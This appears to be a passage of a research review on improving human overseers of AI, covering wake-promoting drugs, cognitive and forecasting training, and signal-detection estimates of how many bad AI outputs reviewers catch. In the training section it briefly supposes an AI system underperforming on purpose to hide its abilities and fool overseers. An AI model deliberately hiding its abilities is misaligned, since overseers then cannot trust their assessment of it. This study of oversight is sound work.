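The newest wake-promoting drugs, called orexin agonists, activate the same receptor as orexin, a chemical messenger that keeps the brain steadily awake. People with narcolepsy type 1 have lost most of the cells that make orexin, so they fall asleep during the day and can suddenly lose muscle strength when they feel a strong emotion.

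The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) approved the first of these drugs, oveporexton, on 5 August for adults with narcolepsy type 1. It went on sale in the United States on 12 November as a schedule IV controlled drug (Kuntz, 2026, *Oveporexton Now Available*). According to *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Alzahrani and Harbi, 2026), China and Japan have also approved it. The US approval does not cover healthy people who work at night.

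The main trials measured how long patients could stay awake while sitting in a dim room with nothing to do. Patients on oveporexton lasted 14 to 20 minutes longer than those on placebo. Orexin agonists such as oveporexton also seem to work in healthy people, whose own orexin system is intact. NeurologyLive's *Takeda’s TAK-861 Shows Promise in Improving Wakefulness in Phase 1 Trial* describes an experiment in which 11 healthy men stayed up overnight and took oveporexton or a placebo. Compared with placebo, the lower dose kept them awake about 18 minutes longer and the higher dose 19 minutes longer. Most reached the 40-minute limit in all four tests on the drug, while only one man did so on placebo.

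Even the lower dose in that experiment totalled 20 mg, five times the maximum daily dose now approved, so the result doesn't show that an approved dose would keep a healthy night worker awake.

A competing drug, ORX750, also kept healthy people awake. *Phase 1 Clinical Data with Orexin Receptor 2 (OX2R) Agonist, ORX750* (Hartman, Kong and colleagues) reports that sleep-deprived volunteers stayed awake 8 minutes longer than on placebo at the lowest dose and 23 minutes longer at the highest. Each dose group had only 8 to 10 people, and the company developing the drug ran the study. *Orexin Agents ORX750 and ORX142 Show Promising Early Phase 1 and 2* (Meglio, 2025) reports similar early results for a third drug, ORX142, from the same company.

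These effects on wakefulness are impressive, but an overseer also has to notice and interpret what is on the screen. The evidence on thinking comes from patients. Oveporexton improved attention, visual memory and abilities such as planning in one trial of people with narcolepsy, though Alzahrani and Harbi point out that this might just be because they were less sleepy. *Safety and pharmacodynamics of a single infusion of danavorexton* reports better vigilance in people with idiopathic hypersomnia, a disorder of excessive sleepiness in which orexin levels are usually normal. Nobody has yet shown that an orexin agonist helps tired but healthy people catch more errors, or that it works better than coffee for this purpose.

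### Side effects and lost sleep

A drug that keeps someone awake on duty may still be active when they go to bed. If the body removes a drug at a steady proportional rate, the share left after t hours is

2^(−t / half-life)

Suppose an overseer takes a dose at 11 p.m. and goes to bed at 9 a.m., ten hours later. Caffeine has a half-life of about five hours, so a quarter of the dose is left at bedtime. Modafinil's half-life is about 15 hours, which leaves 63%. Alzahrani and Harbi give a half-life of 23.2 hours for oveporexton, which leaves about 74%. Oveporexton, the drug with the most striking effects on wakefulness, could therefore be the worst choice for someone who has to sleep in the morning and work again the next night.

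Insomnia is common even among patients who take oveporexton early in the day, as the label directs. It affected 55–60% of them in the main trials, compared with 1% on placebo. Most cases went away within a week, but about 17% had not resolved when the trials ended. More than half the patients also needed to urinate more often, which is a problem for someone who must not leave a monitor unattended.

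Modafinil can cause headaches, nausea and insomnia, and very rarely a dangerous skin reaction. Amphetamine and methylphenidate raise heart rate and blood pressure, and some users become dependent on them. Regular caffeine use leads to tolerance and withdrawal. Oveporexton, a newer drug, may also have potential for abuse. At doses above the medical range, recreational stimulant users liked it more than a placebo, though no more than phentermine, a weight-loss stimulant.

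Broad warnings about "smart drugs" are harder to apply here. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* (Ingegneri, Smeriglio and colleagues, 2025) describes serious harms, but it also covers hallucinogenic plants and synthetic cannabinoids. Its warning about online sellers is more relevant, since an employee who buys modafinil without a prescription can't be sure what the tablets contain and has no doctor checking for problems.

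Researchers know much less about the effects of taking these drugs for months, so an oversight team that used modafinil on every night shift could not predict the effects well. Kelley, Webb and colleagues (2012), in *Cognition enhancement by modafinil*, looked for trials of caffeine, dextroamphetamine and modafinil that met their standards for military research. They found only three, all of modafinil, and concluded that the main gap was evidence on short- and long-term effects in healthy adults.

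### Law and pressure at work

US law puts amphetamine and methylphenidate in schedule II, which has the tightest controls for drugs with an accepted medical use. Modafinil and oveporexton are in schedule IV. All four require a prescription. US doctors can prescribe modafinil for shift work disorder, in which night or rotating work causes persistent sleepiness or insomnia, but a healthy person who dislikes night work does not have this disorder. The European Medicines Agency recommended in 2010 that doctors use modafinil only for narcolepsy, so a European employer has even less scope to plan shifts around its use.

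Armed forces have gone further than civilian employers in using drugs against fatigue, and have had to write rules for it. *Fatigue in military aviation* (Caldwell and Caldwell, 2005) describes how the US Air Force allowed dextroamphetamine, and later modafinil, on certain long missions. Commanders had to authorise the drug and a flight surgeon had to supply it. Pilots gave written consent and first tried a dose on the ground in case they reacted badly. The drugs were a last resort after better scheduling and rest.

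Requiring formal consent doesn't remove the pressure on overseers to take a drug. In 2002 two American pilots who had taken dextroamphetamine mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The pilots' lawyers blamed the drug and argued that pilots could not freely refuse it, because the Air Force could keep a pilot who refused off a mission. The Air Force denied that the drug had caused the attack, and a single case can't settle the question. But the lawyers' argument about consent would also apply to an AI company that gave the important shifts to people who volunteered for pills.

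Employers would also have an incentive to use drugs in place of staff, because a month's supply of modafinil costs far less than another reviewer. A manager who sees that people can stay alert for 14 hours may start scheduling 14-hour shifts, which would prolong the overwork that made the drug seem necessary.

### Breaks, naps and more staff

Unlike any drug, sleep removes the cause of the problem. The people whose mistakes doubled after 24 hours awake were back to normal after one night in bed. Short naps help too. In a NASA study by Rosekind and colleagues (1994), airline pilots on long flights took turns to rest for 40 minutes and slept for about 26 of them. They then had faster reactions and fewer brief episodes of sleep near the end of the flight than pilots who had no rest period. But people are often groggy for a while after waking, so an overseer should not make a major decision in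 the first minutes after a nap.

Caffeine can work as well as a nap over a few hours. One trial in the review by Ker and colleagues found fewer errors with caffeine than with a nap. The two also work well together because caffeine takes a while to act. For fatigue from watching a screen too long, a break is the better remedy, as Mackworth's experiments showed.

Adding staff is expensive. One post that someone must occupy at all hours needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Having two people alternate every half hour doubles that number. But people who oversee AI have options that pilots and surgeons lack. They usually work through a computer, so a company can pass the work from London to San Francisco to Singapore and let everyone work in daylight. It can also pause many AI agents overnight and have a rested person review their requests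 in the morning. This delays the work by a few hours, which matters for some tasks but hardly at all for others.

A drug is still useful when none of these options is available. Suppose a company's monitoring system flags strange behavior at 3 a.m. by an AI agent with access to customer systems. The one engineer who understands the agent has been awake for 20 hours, and a replacement is four hours away. The engineer should first stop the agent if that is safe, because pausing it takes less judgment than diagnosing the problem. If stopping it would itself cause harm, for example because a hospital depends on the agent, the engineer has to keep working, and 200 mg of caffeine is a sensible choice. Caffeine is legal and familiar, and much of it will have worn off by the time the engineer can sleep.

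Modafinil would last longer, but an emergency is a bad time to take it for the first time. An organisation that expects such incidents could follow the Air Force's example and arrange prescriptions and trial doses in advance, for volunteers only. It would also need a second person to check any decision that can't be undone, because the engineer may feel more capable than they are. If it expects incidents often enough to make these arrangements, it probably has enough night work to justify hiring someone for the night shift.

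## Can training improve attention, memory or judgment?

Training can improve judgment about particular kinds of questions, sometimes in less than an hour. Exercises meant to strengthen memory or attention in general do much less, because people mostly get better at the exercises. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks similar to the one practised, from far transfer, which is improvement on different tasks, such as reviewing code better after playing memory games.

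### Exercises for working memory

Much of the research on general training uses the n-back task from the drug trials, where n is how many steps back people must remember. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) used a version set on a virtual street. At each apartment building, a figure appears in a window and a voice says a letter. In a 2-back round, the player presses a button if the window, the letter or both match those from two buildings earlier. Suppose the figure appears top left with the letter K, then bottom right with T, then top left with M. At the third building, the player should report a matching window but not a matching letter. The game raises n as the player improves.

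Twenty-five adults trained on this and two simpler memory games for six weeks, about 13 hours in all. They began at 1.8-back on average and ended at about 5.5-back. Another 24 people played games that trained speed, and 27 did no training. All three groups took a set of mental tests before and after, and did better on several of them the second time, presumably because they had seen similar questions before. But the memory group didn't improve significantly more than the others on any test, including one in which they had to remember letters while doing sums.

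Groups of 25 can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 or more, even if scores before and after training correlate at 0.7. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit. Pooled studies do find a modest benefit for working memory. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.335 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.447). The average improvement was 0.370 for exercises that directly trained working memory.

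These figures probably overstate the benefit of the exercises. One of the meta-analyses, on n-back training, contributed two results. The 0.62 appears to come from tests that were themselves n-back tasks, and the 0.24 from other tests of working memory. Skill at new n-back tasks is of little use to a reviewer, so 0.24 is the more relevant figure. Most participants were healthy adults, but some of the trials included children or patients.

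### What happens to far transfer

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) also studied far transfer, using 332 samples with almost 22,000 participants. They paid particular attention to the control groups, because if a control group does nothing, the trained group may do better simply because its members expect to improve or feel they should try harder. An active control group does another demanding activity, which makes the two groups' expectations more alike. The table shows how the average effects changed when the researchers used only studies with active controls, and when they corrected for publication bias.

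| Effect | All control groups | Active control groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Near transfer from memory training, adults | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Far transfer from all programmes, all ages | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Besides memory training, the programmes included video games, music and chess lessons, and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer differed no more between programmes than chance would predict. Sala and colleagues conclude that the failure of trained skills to generalise is "an invariant of human cognition".

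They also doubt that the near transfer is a real improvement in working memory. People with more working memory tend to reason better, so if training enlarged it, reasoning should improve too. Reasoning didn't improve, so they think trainees probably learned tricks that work on similar tests.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the expected improvement in reasoning is tiny. Clark and colleagues cite correlations between working memory and reasoning ability from 0.3 to 0.9. With a correlation of 0.6, and the same assumption as in the earlier calculation for code review, a true gain of 0.14 in working memory would improve reasoning by

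0.14 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

In adults, memory training had a far-transfer effect of 0.09 compared with active controls, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.17, which is consistent with an effect of 0.08 or with none. The difference hardly matters for an overseer, because in the earlier example of catching signals, an effect of 0.08 would mean catching less than one more signal in a hundred.

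### The critics' replies

The newest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is a little more favourable to training. It covered 55 studies with 3,492 people and separated updating exercises, such as the n-back, from span exercises, in which people simply hold a list in mind. Updating exercises improved abilities other than working memory by 0.120 (0.048 to 0.192), while span exercises had almost no effect on them (0.008), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Fu and colleagues also accepted studies without active controls, and their 0.120 is the same as the figure Sala and colleagues found before removing such studies, so the improvement could largely reflect people's expectations.

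Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022), in *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task*, argue that n-back training improves reasoning by improving performance on an n-back task the person hasn't practised. If so, an average over all trainees could hide a benefit for those whose skill generalises. But researchers can randomly assign people only to training, not to generalising well. Quick or highly motivated learners might improve at both the new n-back task and the reasoning test without the first improvement causing the second.

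The choice of control group can greatly change the estimated benefit of music lessons. In a 2020 meta-analysis of children aged 3 to 16, Sala and Gobet found that music lessons had an overall effect of 0.184 on other abilities, but only 0.056 in studies with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and found that some control groups had practised the skill being tested. For example, some control children had lessons in recognising speech sounds and then took a test of that skill. This compared far transfer from music with near transfer from language lessons, so a result of zero would mean that music had worked just as well. After removing the 21 most lopsided comparisons, Bigand and Tillmann found an effect of 0.234.

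Their objection to those comparisons is sound, but they chose which ones to remove after the results were known. A small benefit for children who take music lessons is also weak evidence that training would help adults at work. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala (2023) reject the optimists' whole case. They argue that chance and weak study designs explain the apparent successes, and that researchers should look for other ways to improve thinking.

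### Mindfulness, exercise and video games

Mindfulness training, in which people practise noticing when their mind wanders and bringing it back, seems closer to what a monitor needs. Syed and colleagues found an effect on working memory of 0.248, which just missed statistical significance (−0.009 to 0.506). They also describe a meta-analysis of 27 trials in which mindfulness training slightly improved attention but did not improve working memory. A small benefit for monitors is possible, but watching a screen for two hours is harder than focusing on one's breathing for ten minutes.

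The results for exercise depend on whether people keep it up. Syed and colleagues estimated the effect of a single session of resistance exercise at 0.35, with an interval that includes zero (−0.05 to 0.75). A separate meta-analysis of 15 trials found that repeated exercise slightly improved working memory, especially over four to twelve weeks, but found no clear improvement from one session. Since exercise has other benefits, an overseer has good reason to do it even if the mental gain is small.

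Comparing people who play video games with people who don't can make the games look more beneficial than they are. In 98 studies, players outperformed non-players on tests of memory and spatial ability. But when researchers assigned people to play, in 63 studies with 3,286 participants, the effect was close to zero. People with good spatial skills may enjoy video games more. Computer exercises designed to improve the mind have done little better among healthy older adults, according to *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025).

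The best sign of a practical benefit comes from a meta-analysis of 12 trials, also described by Syed and colleagues, in which memory training reduced inattention in daily life for up to eight months. But the trials measured inattention with questionnaires, a weak method because people who have spent weeks training may expect to notice a difference. Some participants also had clinical conditions. These results therefore don't show that healthy reviewers would miss fewer errors.

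### An hour of training in forecasting

Training in a particular kind of judgment has a better record. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran four forecasting tournaments. One of the competing university teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or not. Each year the volunteers could forecast 100 to 150 events, such as a Russian test of an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and revise their forecasts until the outcome was known.

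The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, adjust in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that an event will happen, and therefore a 20% chance that it won't. The score is

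if it happens: (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08

if it doesn't: (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.5. The rule rewards people for stating their real confidence. If events of this kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% averages 0.32. One who exaggerates and says 95% averages about 0.37, because the occasional confident mistake adds so much to the score.

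Training in probability improved forecasters' scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth, all statistically significant. The published averages for the fourth year appear to be swapped, because they show the untrained group doing better. The gain is modest. If untrained forecasters average 0.40, a 10% improvement lowers the score to 0.36, which is like assigning a probability of 58% instead of 55% to the outcome that occurs.

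The effect sizes look more impressive, at roughly 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and compare well with the estimates for stimulants in rested people. However, they are based on each person's average over more than 30 questions. Averaging evens out some of the luck, so people's scores vary less and the same improvement counts as a larger effect.

Trained forecasters may also have done better because they tried harder. In the first year they made more forecasts per question, and people who made more forecasts were more accurate. In a statistical analysis, the extra forecasts accounted for only a small part of the benefit. There was a similar pattern in the third year but not in the second or fourth. In the fourth year, trained people reported spending slightly less time on forecasting than untrained people (3.7 hours a week against 4.1). Effort probably explains some of the gain, but not most of it.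 Experience alone did not seem to help, since volunteers who returned for another year did not forecast significantly better than newcomers.

The project also asked trained forecasters which lessons they had used. They were more accurate when they reported comparing an event with similar past events. They were less accurate when they reported reviewing their earlier mistakes, presumably because people do that after a bad forecast. Lessons in politics, which the project added in the third year, showed no benefit. These are correlations, so they don't prove which lesson worked, but looking up how often something has happened is an easy habit to teach.

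A safety officer deciding whether to release a model that has failed a test could use the same method, by asking how often earlier models with similar failures went on to cause trouble. The method helps less with a new kind of failure, because there are few past cases to count. The volunteers were also unusual, since about two thirds of them in the last two tournaments had some graduate education, and the analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. Staff required to take the training might put less effort into it.

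### Training against bias

Telling people about biases is easy but rarely enough. Practice with feedback works better. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) taught people about six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, which also mislead code reviewers. Some watched a video, while others played a game that showed them their own biased choices and let them try again. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times.

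Those participants knew that the researchers were testing them for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Nearly 300 graduate students took the training either before or after completing a business case in one of their courses. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was related to the training. Those who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

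This is better evidence for oversight than any memory exercise provides, because the students had to look for information that contradicted a convenient conclusion. A manager who wants to release a product on schedule faces much the same problem. But the course timetable determined who trained first, so assignment wasn't random, and one business case can't show how the students would behave under real commercial pressure.

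### Learning to recognise AI-made text and faces

In several recent experiments, researchers trained people directly on AI outputs. For *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Participants said which passage a person had written and how sure they were. One group learned after each pair whether they were right, and the other saw their results only at the end.

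Immediate feedback made people significantly more accurate at recognizing AI writing and better at judging when they were right. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, because they had false ideas about AI writing, such as that it would be stiff. Feedback largely corrected this within 17 pairs. The experiment lasted a single sitting, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

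Long experience may improve judgment much further. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested whether five people who often used AI for writing could identify the AI-generated articles in sets of 60, half of which were human-written. They were highly accurate without special training, and their majority verdict was wrong on one of 300 articles. People without this experience did little better than guessing. The five had chosen to use AI heavily, so some of the difference may be due to talent or interest.

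In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested how well 283 people with exceptional memory for faces and 381 people with ordinary ability could spot AI-generated faces. Without training, people with ordinary ability identified only 31% of the AI-generated faces as fake, worse than guessing, because such faces often look more real than real ones. A five-minute lesson on typical flaws, such as badly rendered hair or teeth, raised the figure to 51%. Among people with exceptional ability, it rose from 41% to 64%. These percentages alone don't show whether the lesson improved people's perception or just made them more suspicious, since someone who calls every face fake will catch all the fakes. They also don't show whether the effect lasts for months, because people were tested right after the lesson.

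Lessons on spotting flaws in generated faces may soon go out of date. The faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, and newer systems make fewer and different mistakes. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that people could not reliably tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs, though the system may do best with very famous people because it was trained on so many pictures of them.

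The same problem arises with text. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found GPT-3's writing harder to detect than GPT-2's. In that study, short lessons raised accuracy to 55% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Regular practice on the latest models would probably keep the skill more up to date than a single course, as evidence from heavy ChatGPT users suggests, but AI-written text may contain fewer noticeable signs each year.

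### Learning to doubt an AI system

Recognising AI writing is different from judging whether it is correct. Overseers usually know that an AI system produced the work. They need to find what is wrong with it and resist accepting it just because it looks right.

Letting trainees see an automated system fail seems to help them oversee it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but this did not fully protect them from following bad advice. The experiment supports the method, but it had too few participants and too simple an adviser to give a reliable estimate of how much the method helps.

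General training about AI can also leave a lot of over-reliance in place. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received correct advice from an AI model on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

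### Why specific training works, and where it stops

Sala and colleagues explain the pattern with an idea from 1901, that training transfers to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share elements. Geometry helps with calculus because some of the content overlaps, whereas Latin grammar doesn't help because it lacks that overlap. A forecaster who learns to look up past frequencies can repeat that step on the next question. Someone who learns to track letters and windows on a virtual street can reuse almost none of that skill when reading a legal brief. The same idea explains why chess masters lose their advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

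In the forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on reasoning tests were more accurate in all four years. But training explained more of the differences in accuracy than those scores did, and giving people an hour of training is much easier than raising their intelligence.

Good training for overseers would therefore start with the mistakes a company's own AI systems make. The company could give reviewers real AI-written code with known faults, let them search for them, and show them what they missed. Some faults would have to be subtle, because reviewers who practise on obvious ones may learn to look only for those. The exercise would also need far more faults than ordinary work contains, because, as Caruso and colleagues showed, feedback when problems are rare mostly teaches people to expect none.

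Such training requires someone who knows the right answers. A company can plant a known bug in code for reviewers to find, but it can't easily build a lesson around an error that none of its experts has recognised. Training also can't make up for missing subject knowledge. A reviewer who has learned to resist anchoring and check base rates still won't notice that a proposed drug blocks the wrong enzyme unless they know some biochemistry.

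Expertise can fail when AI doesn't behave as experts expect. Milička and colleagues describe a study of teachers who judged whether students or an AI system had written English essays. Experienced teachers classified good essays slightly more accurately than new teachers did, but they couldn't correctly classify poor ones. They apparently didn't consider that an AI system might write badly on purpose. A system that hides its abilities could similarly fool an overseer who has learned the usual signs of failure.

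People who can't learn to judge the material may still learn to recognise when they can't judge it. In the earlier example, a reviewer referred 30 doubtful cases to a colleague, and eight of the reviewer's 20 mistakes still got through. Suppose feedback teaches the reviewer to pick out doubtful cases better, so that the 30 they refer contain 15 of the mistakes. Only five would then get through, even though the reviewer knows no more about the subject. This works only if the colleague can tell which answers are wrong, and for the most advanced AI work a company may not have anyone who can.

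## How much would these gains change what overseers catch, and does other help do more?

On fairly generous assumptions, an improvement as large as drugs produce would let a reviewer catch three to six more bad items in every hundred. Reading more of the items, or choosing better which ones to read, usually helps more. AI assistance can help too, though some kinds lead people to accept the AI's mistakes. Most of these comparisons rest on simplified calculations, so the results depend a good deal on the assumptions.

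### Catching bad items

Imagine a reviewer who checks 100,000 AI outputs, 100 of which are bad. We can measure the reviewer's skill with d′, the sensitivity from signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also uses for AI models that check recommendations. To calculate it, we need the hit rate (the share of bad items flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good ones flagged):

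d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who can't tell good from bad has a d′ of zero.

Assume that d′ is 1.5 and that the reviewer flags 1% of good items. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so

hit rate = Φ(1.5 − 2.33) ≈ 0.20

The reviewer catches about 20 of the 100 bad items and needlessly stops about 1,000 good ones.

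To use an effect size in this formula, we first have to convert it to a change in d′. We assume that reviewers' d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an SMD of 0.4 adds 0.2 to d′. We also assume that the whole gain carries over from the laboratory test to reviewing, and that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The last column of the table is for a reviewer who has time to read only 5% of the items, picked at random.

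| Gain (SMD) | d′ | Bad items caught, reading everything | Bad items caught, reading 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 23 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 37 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 57 | 2.8 |

Gains of 0.2 and 0.4 are about what the pooled trials of methylphenidate found in rested adults. There is no good evidence that any drug produces a gain of 1 or 2.

For someone who reads everything, a gain of 0.4 is worth having because it raises the number of bad items caught by almost a third. But probably not all of the gain would carry over to reviewing. If attention has a correlation of only 0.3 with reviewing skill, as in the earlier code review example, a gain of 0.42 in attention becomes a gain of only 0.13 in reviewing skill, and the reviewer catches 22 bad items instead of 20. The estimate also depends on how much reviewers are assumed to differ. If d′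 varied twice as much from person to person, a full gain of 0.4 would raise the catch to 33.

The starting d′ of 1.5 may be too high. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command, while people in ordinary use reject about 3% of requests. If all those rejections were false alarms, d′ would be about 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different settings and some of the rejections were surely justified. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.8 and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 6 bad items, or 9 with a gain of 0.4.

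An organisation can replace these guesses by planting known errors and measuring how many its own reviewers catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a single test contains few errors, so a reviewer may catch all or none of them, which makes d′ infinite. It recommends adding a half to each count and estimating d′ across several tests.

If sleep loss lowers d′ by 0.8 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the reviewer catches only 11 bad items. A drug that reverses half the loss raises this to 15, and a night's sleep raises it to 20.

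The reviewer could also catch more simply by flagging more. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same rested reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 catches 44 bad items, more than an enhancement of a full standard deviation would achieve at 1%. The price is about 5,000 good items stopped instead of 1,000. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold, which in simplified form is

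β = (good items / bad items) × (cost of stopping a good item / cost of missing a bad one)

Here the reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. In this example, flagging 1% of good items is right if a miss is about 94 times as harmful as a false alarm, and flagging 5% is right if it is about 260 times as harmful. If the bad items are dangerous commands, the higher ratio seems easily justified. A manager who tells reviewers how harmful a miss is, and doesn't punish them for false alarms, may therefore help them catch more bad items than a stimulant would.

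### Reading more items, or the right ones

A reviewer who reads a random 5% of the items sees about 5 of the 100 bad ones and catches one. Doubling the coverage to 10% raises the catch to two. That is a larger improvement than any in the table except the last, and far larger than the drug-sized gains. Even a reviewer who never missed anything would catch only about 5 while reading 5% at random.

At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Under the assumptions above, a team that reviews 89% of the work catches 18 of every 100 bad items. A team that reviews 68% also catches 18 if every member has a gain of 0.4, so an enhancement of that size would only have made up for the lost coverage.

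The comparison is unfair in that it ignores cost. Doubling coverage means paying for twice as many hours, while a cup of coffee costs very little. If a cheap, safe drug helped reviewers catch 30% more, a team of ten would catch as much as a team of thirteen. The main objection to relying on such a drug is that the full 30% gain is unlikely.

Reviewers can catch more bad items without reading more if they choose better what to read. Suppose an automatic filter ranks all 100,000 items by how suspicious they look, and half the bad ones land in the top 5%. The reviewer still reads 5,000 items, but these now include 50 bad ones, of which the reviewer catches 10, ten times as many as before. The filter's accuracy here is invented, and a real filter could do much worse on kinds of failure that its designers never imagined, so the reviewer should still spend some time on randomly chosen items.

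### A small gain against a much stronger player

The detection example assumes that bad items stay equally hard to spot. Chess shows what a small gain is worth against a much more capable opponent. Chess ratings predict a player's average score from the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player who used to score 50% against equal opponents and now scores 55% has gained

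400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points

That is about as much as modafinil or methylphenidate added in the chess trial by Franke and colleagues, if we accept the disputed analysis that left out games lost on time. Against an equal opponent, the gain is useful and worth an extra point every 20 games. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, it raises the expected score from about 1.0% to 1.2%, or one extra point in roughly 460 games.

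The present gap is slightly larger. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen at the top of the December list with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. The chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). With a difference of 848 points, a gain of 35 points would raise Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish from 0.75% to 0.92%. Closing the gap would take about 24 such gains. Chess programs get their ratings by playing one another and almost never play rated humans, so the two scales don't have the same zero point and the real gap could be noticeably larger or smaller than 848.

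An overseer only has to check the AI system's moves, not beat it, and can often take extra time, look at what happened afterwards or ask another program. The chess figures fit best when the overseer has to judge how good a move is without any of this help.

Help from a weaker program doesn't necessarily close the gap either. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then rated fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish with help from an older chess program and lost 1.5 to 0.5. Two games are weak evidence, but many plans for AI oversight also have a person and a weaker AI system judge a stronger one.

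### How long a one-off gain lasts

An enhancement raises a person's performance once, while AI keeps improving. If some measure of AI doubles every T months, a one-off human gain of a fraction g on the same measure keeps pace for

t = T × log₂(1 + g) months

Volume is the easiest measure to compare. The developers whom He and colleagues studied doubled their output in ten months. If output grew steadily over that period, a reviewer who became 10% faster would have kept up for

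10 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 1.4 months

or about six weeks.

On the GPQA science questions, which test knowledge, a 10% improvement would raise the PhD experts' score from about 65% to 71.5%. The best AI score rose by 55 percentage points in two to three years. At that average rate, AI gains 6.5 points in three or four months.

These comparisons are loose. A percentage point on a test isn't a fixed unit of ability, and the leading models now score so close to full marks on GPQA that it can barely measure further progress. The test also measures how well someone answers questions, whereas an overseer judges answers they didn't write. Even "10% better" is ambiguous, because in the earlier example a reviewer whose d′ rises by 10%, from 1.5 to 1.65, catches 22% more bad items.

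A more capable AI system also doesn't always need a proportionally better overseer. It may make fewer mistakes, and some of those it still makes may be no harder to check. Volume is the most worrying part of the comparison, because each new item needs some attention however good the system is.

### Combining human and AI ratings

If AI is improving so much faster than people, it makes sense to have AI help with oversight. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a task that raters do in practice, judging whether sentences are factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by the AI model Gemini, for which careful human raters had already established the correct verdicts.

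An AI rater searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for ordinary paid raters working alone.

The AI rater was clearly more accurate than the human raters overall, but less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human votes on these 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the human raters could see web evidence that the AI had found.

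The AI rater alone made about 236 mistakes. Combining it with unaided people reduced that to 205, and combining it with people who had evidence reduced it to 167, 29% fewer than the AI alone. People had to look at only 15% of the sentences.

These results are probably slightly inflated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. The raters who saw the evidence also took part later and were drawn from the same pool, so some had already practised. In a still later round, the combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who saw no evidence, which suggests that practice accounts for part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

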